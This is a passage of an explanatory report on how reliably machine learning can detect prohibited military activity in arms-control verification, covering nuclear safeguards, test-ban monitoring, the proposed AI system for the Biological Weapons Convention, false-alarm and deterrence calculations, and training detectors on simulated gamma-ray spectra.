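# Reliability of machine learning for detecting prohibited military activity in verification regimes

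## What verification regimes look for, and where machine learning is used

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state is keeping to a limit or ban on weapons that it has accepted. A verification regime is the set of rules, instruments and bodies the parties use to do this. The state being checked is the inspected state, and the state or organisation that checks it is the inspecting party. People do some of the checking on the ground, by measuring and counting, and some from a distance, with satellites or seismometers. Machine learning, a family of methods in which a program derives its rules from examples, is used mainly because these instruments now produce far more data than people can review.

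Nearly all the practical evidence on how well machine learning detects prohibited military activity comes from nuclear verification. Nuclear material is radioactive, states need fairly specialised plants to make it, and inspectors have been measuring it for more than sixty years. Results from nuclear verification may well not hold for chemical or biological weapons.

### How states check one another

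Most regimes start with a state declaring what it holds and where it keeps it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how this has worked across three families of nuclear agreement. The widest is safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Under safeguards, a state must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors then visit, measure the material, compare the building with its declared layout, and leave cameras running between visits.

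The treaties between Washington and Moscow worked similarly, but without an intermediary agency. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, START and New START, each side listed the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons. The other side checked the list through on-site inspections and "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. SALT I and SORT had no inspections and relied entirely on satellites and, Baker presumes, spies.

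A ban on nuclear tests works differently because it prohibits an event that nobody declares. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that is preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, relies on a network of about 300 stations. Some record vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the sea and air, and others detect radioactive particles and gases (radionuclides). Analysts use these records to work out where and when an event occurred. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a standing inspectorate, checks for chemical weapons using declarations, visits and laboratory analysis. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) cited three OPCW reports which concluded that munitions from the Ukrainian front contained riot control agents.

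The condition of these regimes varies widely in late 2026. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Much of its verification had already stopped, since inspectors had not travelled since 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. But now neither side has a legal right to data or visits, and each relies on its own satellites again. The three bilateral systems that Baker counted as the strongest, those of the INF Treaty, START and New START, have all lapsed. Safeguards continue, and the treaties behind them commit all but ten states to remain without nuclear weapons. The test-ban stations also operate, but their treaty has never entered into force, and until it does no state can demand the on-site inspection that it provides for after a suspicious event. The ban on biological weapons has no verification regime.

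### Declared items and undeclared ones

A tool that does well at checking declared sites may be of little use in searching for undeclared ones.

At a declared site, the inspecting party knows the coordinates, has earlier pictures and measurements for comparison, and has the operator's consent to the cameras. It only has to check whether a particular building currently matches what the state reported about it. A search for undeclared sites has none of these aids. It must cover a whole territory without a record of ordinary activity in each area, and a state that is cheating will be trying to hide the site.

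The difference shows up even in instruments that don't use machine learning. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021), a chapter in a volume edited by Malte Göttsche and Alexander Glaser, covers detectors for antineutrinos, which are particles that a working reactor emits and that pass through almost any shielding. Confirming that a nearby reactor is running is relatively easy with these detectors, but discovering an unknown reactor from regional distances is vastly harder. The chapter also covers wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or plants across a region and look for traces of nuclear work. An extensive early study judged covert plutonium separation to be easier to detect this way than most other activities, and gas-centrifuge enrichment plants to be the hardest. The cost could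 be very high, depending on the detection probability and false-alarm rate that states would accept. As of 2021 the IAEA did not use the method and would have needed its Board of Governors' approval to start.

In each of Baker's three families, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, though its weaker predecessors did fail. The IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded by strengthening safeguards, in particular through Additional Protocols, agreements that make it politically much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites.

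"No known major failure" deserves some caution, because an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record, and the record contains at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strong systems. Still, the pattern matters when judging a machine-learning tool. Good results at declared sites are very little evidence that the tool can find hidden ones, which is the task at which regimes have failed.

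### What makes a violation recognisable

A signature is an observable trace by which someone can recognise an activity, such as a shape on the ground, a vibration, a radioactive gas or a pattern of purchases. Reliable detection depends on whether the prohibited activity has a signature that the permitted activity lacks.

Missile silos are about as easy to verify as any weapons site. An article in War on the Rocks draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compared silo-based missiles with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay in place and resemble few civilian structures, so a satellite can count them without anyone's permission. Biological weapons work is harder to distinguish from civilian activity, since a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Biotechnology is also deeply integrated into ordinary industry, so an inspector who enters a building to check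 what it produces will see commercially valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Andrew Coe and Vaynman, whose work the article also uses, argue that arms control is rare largely because the access that gives assurance can also expose weaknesses for an adversary to exploit later.

Better satellite images help with monitoring missile silos but hardly help with fermenters, because neither sharper nor more frequent images can show what is growing in a tank under a roof. The first Landsat satellite could resolve details of about 80 metres in 1972, IKONOS-2 reached one metre in 1999, and the sharpest commercial satellites now reach about 30 centimetres. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's chapter, further gains in sharpness are no longer critical, and the present revolution is in how often satellites return.

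The problem is also legal. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the biological weapons talks, explains the ban's "general purpose criterion" in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Under this criterion, everything relevant is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The ban stays up to date because it covers even pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But the same organism in the same vessel can be lawful in one building and a violation in another, depending on intentions and amounts. Photographs sometimes provide evidence of amounts but can't show intentions, and a model that learns from photographs has the same limit.

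Underground nuclear tests fall somewhere between silos and fermenters in how hard they are to identify. On-site inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The War on the Rocks article recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

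### The American proposal for the biological weapons ban

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Verifying compliance with the BWC is the hardest task anyone has proposed for machine detection.

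The announcement in Trump's UN speech surprised bioweapons specialists. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, recalls that the United States refused in 2001 to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate, and that discussion had largely stagnated since. Some experts now think real verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can make either medicines or weapons. Russia nonetheless called Trump's idea "brilliant". Fluegel sees the speech more as a political opening than a technical plan, and reports that no expert expects AI to solve the verification problem on its own.

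Not much followed. By 22 October the United States was inviting other countries to join in "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", a much vaguer proposal than one system. Five days later it claimed in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI "will increase confidence in arms control agreements". Jean Pascal Zanders, a long-time observer of the talks, writes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that he had expected a concept note or a working paper for the December meetings. None came, and American officials instead held a lunchtime side event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three questions for discussion.

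At that event Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI might flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, improve the screening of DNA orders, and help states fill in their voluntary reports. On verification, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI in his closing remarks on the subject. According to Zanders in The Trench, the panel sidestepped a campaigner's questions about how anyone would ensure that such a system works. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) records that the formal meeting of the treaty's parties opened and closed on the same day after Russian procedural objections.

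The talks themselves have progressed slowly and on other questions. They are meant to produce a report for the treaty's Review Conference in 2027, and the draft would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification. In February 2026 the United States wanted to confine that group's verification work to the treaty's first two articles, which contain the core prohibitions. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding", according to Guthrie's daily reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). When that session opened, delegations had submitted one working paper, from Iran, about attacks on peaceful facilities. When it closed, 93.5 per cent of the draft had formal or informal agreement. Negotiators have five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. In NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel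 and Gabrielle Essix doubt whether the progress so far is enough to finish on time.

An AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention would have to rely on voluntary reports, open sources and whatever governments chose to hand over, because the convention has no mandatory declarations comparable to those under safeguards and no inspectors to collect samples. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that the proposal can't create a regime to which the parties have not agreed, though it could improve how they collect and compare information. In CBW Events (2025), Guthrie observed that a system for "everyone" implied a shared one, and asked what information would be used to train it. Real examples of covert biological programmes are few, and states would not want to circulate the details.

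### From input to alarm

Of the many things called "AI" in these debates, detectors matter most for verification. A detector consists of a machine-learning model, which scores a piece of data for signs of prohibited activity, and a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

For satellite images, the operator cuts each image into small tiles, and the model turns the numbers in a tile (brightness in several bands of colour or infrared) into a single score, say between 0 and 1. The model learned to do this from examples that people labelled or from a stock of ordinary scenes. Tiles that score above the threshold go to a human analyst, and in most systems nobody looks at the others again. Unless somebody has separately checked the scores against known outcomes, they only rank the tiles. A tile with a score of 0.9 ranks above one with 0.8, but does not necessarily have a 90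 per cent chance of showing a violation.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no violation. A miss is a violation that raises no alarm, and the miss rate is the share of violations that the detector misses. Detection probability is one minus the miss rate.

The threshold trades one error against the other, as a small invented example shows. Say a model scores 100 tiles, of which five show a covert building site. With the threshold at 0.5 it raises an alarm on four of the five and on ten of the harmless 95, so the miss rate is 20 per cent and the analyst has 14 tiles to look at. With the threshold at 0.8 the false alarms fall from ten to three, but the detector now catches only two of the five sites, and the miss rate is 60 per cent. The model is the same in both cases. Somebody has to choose, and the choice resembles the one between three inspections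 and seven. (In practice the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real violations, is far lower than five in a hundred, which makes false alarms a much bigger burden than they appear here.)

The model also usually detects something several steps short of a violation, which may be a new roof, a lorry at a gate, or a transport cask crossing a camera's view. Whether the cask matters depends on whether the operator declared that movement. At a declared site, the detector only has to pick up something that the declaration doesn't cover. This is another reason why the biological case is so hard, because without a required declaration there is nothing definite to compare an alarm with.

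### Which uses are real

Schörnig (2022) calls AI a very promising addition to arms control, but a more difficult one than earlier additions such as satellites, aircraft and sensors, and warns against both exaggerated hopes and unjustified fears. Current practice varies considerably by type of data, and it is easy to mistake routine use of an instrument for routine use of machine learning on its output.

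Satellite images are the clearest example of that confusion. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, an IAEA article of October 2022 by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, describes image analysis as routine work by human analysts, who use it to test a state's declarations, plan visits, follow changes at known sites and look for undeclared activity. In 2021, the German Federal Foreign Office reported that a number of studies had demonstrated the potential of automated alerts for changes at a nuclear site. Demonstrated potential is far short of a regime relying on such alerts, although some researchers already propose that satellites should replace inspections. The case for automation is still strong, because constellations of small satellites photograph the whole planet daily and no team of analysts can examine every image.

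The IAEA has gone further with surveillance cameras. In 2021 it maintained over 1,300 at nuclear facilities, running around the clock, and inspectors have to review the recordings for undeclared access to material or misuse of the facility. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei describe AI as the basis of the next generation of review software. "Next generation" suggests the software was still in development or on trial at that date, and it may have entered wider use in the four years since. Reviewing this footage is probably the easiest of the visual tasks, because the camera is fixed, the room is familiar and the operator has declared which movements to expect.

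Machine learning has its strongest claim to routine use in seismic monitoring. Software at the CTBTO has long drafted the list of events that analysts then correct. For several years its data centre has also run NET-VISA, a statistical model developed by Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, with parameters estimated from past recordings. Analysts decide which of the events it proposes to keep. NET-VISA matches signals from different stations to the same event and locates that event. Deciding whether the event was an explosion is a later step, and neural networks for that step are still mostly a research subject.

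Machine learning is further behind in radiation measurement. Inspectors routinely identify nuclear material by measuring the energy spectrum of its gamma rays. Conventional software compares the peaks in the spectrum with those of known isotopes, which works adequately when the sample is close and the signal strong. Researchers have trained neural networks on weaker or mixed spectra, mostly using laboratory and simulated data. For networks of sensors spread over a region, the German Federal Foreign Office's chapter describes machine learning as a way to flag suspect patterns in noisy data for a specialist to examine. Efforts to measure how much this would help were still under way in 2021. One obstacle is that interpreting an unusual reading requires knowing what declared plants release, and operators of commercial reprocessing plants have been reluctant to publish daily or hourly figures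 for their emissions of krypton-85, a radioactive gas.

Documents are the broadest category and the hardest to define. They include declarations, inspection reports, trade records, scientific papers and news. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei describe AI's potential to help the IAEA bring these sources together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, cites its own work applying machine learning to prevent nuclear proliferation, which took place outside any treaty. Fluegel mentions scanning open sources for hints of covert biological weapons programmes. No treaty body does this under agreed rules, so for the BWC it is only a proposal.

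In all five areas, by design, a person reviews an alarm before it has any consequence. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Arms Control and EDT*, most commentators want AI to assist human officials, not replace them. The same course text expresses scepticism that new technology can make up for a lack of trust between states.

A detector can fail for three main reasons. First, examples of real violations are scarce, so the developer trains the model on substitutes and can barely measure how often it will miss real violations. Second, an inspected state that wants to cheat will study what raises an alarm and change its activity, or how that activity looks, to avoid detection. Third, human reviewers may accept the output without enough checking, especially after months in which nearly every alarm has been false and no missed violation has come to light. These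 causes can also make one another worse. For example, a state that knows how few examples the developer had can guess which activities the model is likely to miss, and a reviewer who relies on the model will not be looking for them.

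## Working out how many errors the regime can tolerate

It is safer to set error requirements before training a model than to choose a threshold afterwards, when the developer has to accept whatever error rates the model allows. The requirements are the minimum probability that a violation raises an alarm and the number of false alarms the inspecting party can investigate. Calculating whether any model could meet both takes a few minutes and can rule out a detector before anyone has collected an image.

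### How many alarms are real

Suppose an inspecting party examines 10,000 satellite images a month, and one of them shows a violation. Its detector has a detection probability of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it raises an alarm on one in a hundred images that show nothing prohibited. In an average month it raises about 100 false alarms (1 per cent of 9,999) and 0.9 true ones, so under 1 per cent of its alarms are real despite the low false-alarm rate.

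Bayes' rule gives this share for any detector. Write r for the base rate, p for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = rp / (rp + (1 − r)f)

With r at 0.0001, p at 0.9 and f at 0.01, the share of flagged images that show a violation is 0.89 per cent. In terms of odds, the chance that a given image shows a violation is 1 to 9,999 before the alarm. An alarm multiplies those odds by p/f, which is 90, raising them to about 1 to 111. The alarm is quite strong evidence, but a violation remains very unlikely because the initial odds were so low.

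Here 99 per cent of alarms are false, even though the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. That rate is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false, but it is the share of cases without prohibited activity that trigger an alarm.

Improving the detection probability barely helps. A detector that caught every violation would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.89 to only 0.99 per cent. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 0.9 false alarms a month, or one for about every 11,000 harmless images (roughly 0.009 per cent). Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the detector would miss more violations.

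The base rate in this example is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for covert weapons work. If violations appeared once a year instead of once a month, the same detector would raise about 1,200 false alarms a year and an average of 0.9 true ones. The number of false alarms per month hardly depends on the base rate, so it makes a better requirement than the share of alarms that are real. Whether 100 a month is too many depends on how long a reviewer needs to check each one.

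### Adding a second detector

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both will flag only 0.01 per cent of harmless images. That is about one false alarm a month, and about 45 per cent of joint alarms are real. However, the chance that both detectors catch a violation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the miss rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

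The large gain depends on assuming that the models' errors are independent, which is seldom true. Cloud and long shadows in an image affect both models that analyze it. If the models were trained on the same examples, they probably share any errors those examples contained, and a harmless building that resembles a prohibited one is likely to cause a false alarm in both. Misses also coincide, because a state that puts a roof over an excavation hides it from both models.

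The IAEA draws a similar distinction for physical measurements. Random error shrinks as an inspector repeats a measurement, because the deviations cancel out. Systematic error stays constant over the series, so repetition can't reduce it. Adding a second model trained on the same data is largely like repeating a measurement, so it does little to reduce systematic error.

Even modest dependence between two detectors removes most of the benefit of requiring both to raise an alarm. Suppose that when one detector raises a false alarm, the other does so on the same image one time in ten instead of one in a hundred. Joint false alarms then rise from one a month to ten, and only about 8 per cent of joint alarms are real.

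| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection probability | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 81% | 1 | 45% |
| Both must agree, one false alarm in ten shared | 81–90% | 10 | about 8% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 99% | 199 | 0.5% |

Detectors that use different physical evidence, such as photographs and seismic records, should share fewer errors than two image models. The developer still has to measure the overlap on real data before multiplying their error probabilities.

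The same problem affects repeated looks at one site. If the detector misses a covert building in January because the site looks like a farm, it will probably miss it in June too. The chance of missing the building in all six monthly examinations is therefore likely to be higher than the one in a million expected from six independent looks, each with a 90 per cent chance of detection.

### The numbers that safeguards already use

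Nuclear inspectors have set requirements of this kind for decades. The current definitions, in the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), specify how much material matters, how soon inspectors must detect its loss, how likely they must be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm.

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

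The time allowed for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for material still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are deliberately short because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

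Detection probability comes in standard levels. When inspectors can't measure every container in a store, they choose a low, medium or high level, 20, 50 or 90 per cent, and calculate how many containers to check. The IAEA formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where N is the number of containers, β is the accepted probability of a miss, and D is the smallest number of containers that a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four. Inspectors need to check six containers for a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, 16 for a 50 per cent chance and 44 for a 90 per cent chance.

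The formula assumes that anyone who checks an emptied container will notice that it has been emptied. The IAEA warns that the achieved detection probability can be lower than the chosen level, because it depends on the chance of selecting a suspect item multiplied by the chance of identifying it correctly. If the instrument recognises an emptied container only 70 per cent of the time, checking 44 containers gives a detection probability of about 77 per cent instead of 90. The same multiplication applies to an image detector. If satellites have a 70 per cent chance of obtaining a clear picture of a site while the evidence is visible, and a model recognises 90 per cent of violations in those pictures, the regime's detection probability is 63 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent that developers tend to report.

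The IAEA chooses a false-alarm probability before running a test, and gives 1 per cent as an example of the generally small values it uses. That figure applies to a statistical test of a plant's accounts and can't simply be carried over to images. A plant that closes its accounts once a year would produce a false alarm about once a century, whereas checking 10,000 images a month at the same rate would produce about a hundred false alarms a month. A requirement has to state what counts as one test and how many tests there will be.

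Plant accounts also show how severe the trade-off between false alarms and misses can be. In a plant that handles nuclear material as liquid or powder, the measured stock never quite matches the books, and inspectors test whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. At plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects this error to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. If such a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, the standard deviation is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg). With normally distributed errors and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test would detect the loss of 8 kg only about 6 per cent of the time. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would increase detection to 20 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, inspectors would have to accept a false alarm in more than two thirds of tests. No threshold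 keeps both error rates acceptably low, which is one reason the IAEA complements accounting with seals and cameras.

Reaching a high detection probability also takes disproportionate effort for the last few targets. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers a fleet of inspection satellites that would check other satellites for nuclear warheads, with a 90 per cent probability of detecting a single warhead anywhere among the targets. Using some other method for 67 awkwardly placed targets, 0.8 per cent of the total, would save 11 inspection platforms, or 16 per cent of the effort. The study recommends this, but it is sensible only if the other method works, because a state could otherwise put its warhead on one of the 67.

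All these numbers depend on a unit for measuring violations. An image detector needs its own equivalent of the significant quantity, perhaps a building above a certain size that appears within a certain number of weeks. It is hard to see what the unit would be for biological weapons, because a state could grow a large stock of an organism from a vial.

### Why the base rate depends on the detector

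A change in the detector can change the base rate of violations, because a state considers the chance that the inspecting party will catch it before deciding whether to violate. The frequency of a disease doesn't respond to the test in this way, but Bayes' rule treats both base rates as fixed inputs.

Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Dresher and Kuhn began with arms reduction treaties, and asked how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods when the other side can count the visits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that the problem is a game, not just a matter of statistics, because a state that wants to hide a violation can manipulate the data.

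The simplest version needs only three outcomes. Let compliance be worth 0 to the state, an undetected violation be worth a gain of d, and a detected one cost it b. If the detection probability is p, violating is worth on average

(1 − p)d − pb

The state has no reason to violate if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives d ≤ p(d + b), so violation is deterred when

p ≥ d/(d + b)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, a detection probability of 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, 10 per cent is enough, and if the gain is nine times the loss, the regime needs 90 per cent. A mediocre detector can therefore deter as well as an excellent one if the consequences of being caught are more severe.

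If a regime deters every violation, the base rate is zero and every alarm is false, however good the detector. Avenhaus and Canty note in the chapter *Inspector Leadership* of their book *Compliance Quantified* that inspected parties do in practice comply in the vast majority of cases. But a regime that misses every violation also produces only false alarms, so the alarm record alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

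Being confident of catching a violation can require a much higher detection probability than deterring one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause the development of their most advanced AI. Compliance is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an advance that the other side catches in time 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. The formula gives a required detection probability of 32 per cent, which matches Gan's result. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

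If the two countries found this intolerable and wanted to cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, they would need about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's model monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. On the example's figures, the most they would pay for is a detection probability of about 49 per cent, so demanding 90 per cent would leave them with no agreement. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says the main ones are not based on evidence, so the percentages cannot guide real policy. But in general, a government that insists on near-certain detection may be asking for more than deterrence requires and more than the other side will accept.

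### What the simple condition leaves out

Analysts have to estimate d, what a particular government would gain from a weapon, and b, what it would suffer if others found out. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, accept that analysts can often estimate such payoffs only roughly. In many of their games, however, the best inspection plan against a state that has decided to cheat is also a best plan against one that the inspections would deter. The inspecting party can therefore adopt that plan without knowing which kind of state it faces, although it still won't know whether the plan deters the state from cheating.

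The formula also ignores timing. It treats a violation as either caught or not caught, though a late discovery may be worth very little. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) finds that if timing is irrelevant, the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a miss are enough to design the test. Otherwise, the date of each inspection matters. One example from Avenhaus and Krieger divides, say, a year into four periods, with a final inspection at the end and one extra visit on any of the three dates in between. The state gains d for every period in which its violation goes undiscovered. If the visit always came on the middle date, a state could count on two periods. An inspector who instead picks among the three dates at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, limits the state to an average of 11/6 periods, whenever it starts. The state then does worse on average by violating if b is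 more than 11/6 times d. The improvement over a fixed date is small, but it requires no extra visits.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. Avenhaus and Krieger assign a loss to both sides when a state that has behaved legally triggers an alarm. If the state expects a false alarm with probability a over the period, and would lose c from it, compliance is worth −ac instead of 0, and the required detection probability rises to (d + ac)/(d + b). With d at 1 and b at 3, the required probability is 25 per cent without false alarms. It rises to 30 per cent if the state faces a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm in which it would lose as much as it would gain by cheating. Only alarms that reach the state as an accusation or an unwelcome visit count, because the state loses nothing when an analyst dismisses an alarm at a desk.

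The formula must use the detection probability for the method of cheating that the state would choose, which is probably the one the detector handles worst. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) gives an example from an antineutrino detector. To keep the reactor's power secret, the host state is allowed to vary the distance between reactor and detector within an agreed range. The inspectors must keep false alarms below 5 per cent at every permitted distance, so the host can pick the arrangement that forces them to set the highest threshold, which lowers their chance of noticing a diversion. The study therefore examines the detection probability that the inspectors can count on whatever the host does. An average over a test set is a poor substitute for that figure, because the state will not pick its method of cheating at random.

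Even after an alarm, the state loses b only if a reviewer believes the alarm, an authorised body makes a finding and other governments act on it. If, for example, those steps follow a true alarm with probabilities of 75, 100 and 50 per cent, a detector with a detection probability of 90 per cent gives the state a 34 per cent chance of being punished. Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of that chance, which may be too high or too low.

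The last omission is the inspecting party's own incentives. Once a state is complying, inspections look like wasted money, but reducing them makes cheating attractive again. The theoretical remedy is "inspector leadership", in which the inspecting party announces its inspection strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a state that faces such a commitment acts legally as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Krieger add that the commitment makes little difference when misses are the only possible error, but can produce compliance that would not otherwise occur when false alarms are unavoidable. For a machine-learning system, this would mean fixing the alarm threshold and the follow-up budget in advance, and keeping to both through years in which no alarm proves real. The inspecting party can announce how often it will inspect without publishing the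 model itself, which could help a state evade detection.

### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over on-site inspections that helped keep underground explosions out of the 1963 test-ban treaty was about detection probability, although the negotiators argued over the number of visits. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept inspections again, but no more than two or three. Kennedy replied that his negotiator had mentioned only a number between eight and ten, well below the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

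Better instruments explain part of this. *Towards a Test Ban*, an article of the time in the Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported Washington's position that underground tests below five kilotons could escape detection from abroad, but said that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Better instruments can't explain all of it, since officials with access to the same science disagreed. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records a dispute within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary.

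Suppose, as an invented example, that seismologists record 70 events a year that might be either earthquakes or explosions, a state hides five tests among them, and inspectors choose events at random and recognise any test site they visit. Three inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. By the condition for deterrence, three inspections are enough if the state would lose at least four times as much from exposure as it would gain from testing in secret, and seven are enough if it would lose about 1.4 times as much. Seismologists can count the ambiguous events and perhaps reduce their number. But reasonable officials could disagree indefinitely about whether Moscow stood to lose four times its gain or only twice, because that was a judgement about Soviet leaders and about what Washington would do if it caught them.

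In April 1963, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report based on unnamed sources, described a new Anglo-American compromise proposal of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Setting a seven-year total had one technical merit, since a state could not be sure that inspectors had used up their visits for the year. The proposal failed, and on 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*.

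*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, although the available technology has also set limits. In 1963 the two governments never agreed on how much uncertainty to tolerate. Instead, they left underground tests out of the treaty's ban, which, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, removed the need for on-site inspections.

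## Training on simulated violations

A model needs examples of violations to learn from. These are scarce because most states comply, the ones that cheat hide it, and governments classify much of what they know about weapons work. Even images of ordinary military vehicles are scarce, which *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen, 2026) attributes to operational security and the cost of collection. Some lawful facilities are rare too. There are only about 400 nuclear power plants in the world, according to *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues, 2024).

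The usual substitute is synthetic data, which comes from simulation or image generation instead of measurement. A developer can simulate as many violations as the model needs, knows the correct answer for each, and can change one condition at a time. But the model then learns what violations look like in the simulator. If real ones look different, the result is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Testing the model on more simulated data won't reveal the problem.

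### Gamma rays from a very small nuclear test

The most thorough recent example concerns nuclear tests too small for the test-ban treaty's monitoring stations to detect. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but the nuclear powers have largely read this as a "zero-yield standard", which permits subcritical tests. In these tests, explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experts often estimate that the smallest test the stations could detect has a yield of about a ton of TNT. The United States has accused Russia and China of breaking the standard at very low yields.

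*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether inspectors could work out the yield of a small nuclear test (the energy released, given as a weight of TNT) by visiting the site afterwards. States usually conduct such tests inside a steel vessel in an underground chamber. The debris contains leftover plutonium and fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, and some of their gamma rays pass through the vessel wall. A higher yield produces more fission products, so the gamma rays carry information about the yield.

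The researchers began with a physics model that calculates the fission products that build up in the plutonium before the test, tracks neutrons through the compressed metal, and calculates how the debris decays over the months before the inspectors' measurement. In the model, the debris lies evenly over the vessel's inner wall, and a germanium detector 20 cm outside the vessel records the gamma rays in 3,000 energy bins.

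They then varied everything that inspectors might not know. The simulations cover 1,000 yields between 0.1 milligrams and one ton of TNT, 11 delays between the test and the measurement (30 to 365 days), six wall thicknesses (3 to 8 cm), ten masses of plutonium (0.15 to 3 kg) and two shapes of the plutonium before the test. The researchers also tried five measurement durations, from 1.5 to 24 hours, which inspectors would control. This gives 6.6 million combinations. The researchers made ten copies of each with different random noise, to imitate the fluctuations in real photon counts, for a total of 66 million spectra.

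The model does not see the raw spectra. The researchers divided the size of 82 fission-product peaks in each spectrum by the size of one plutonium-239 peak. Dividing removes much of the uncertainty about where in the vessel the debris has settled, provided that fission products and plutonium settle in the same places. In simplified form, each ratio follows

ratio = kSD(r + cY/m)

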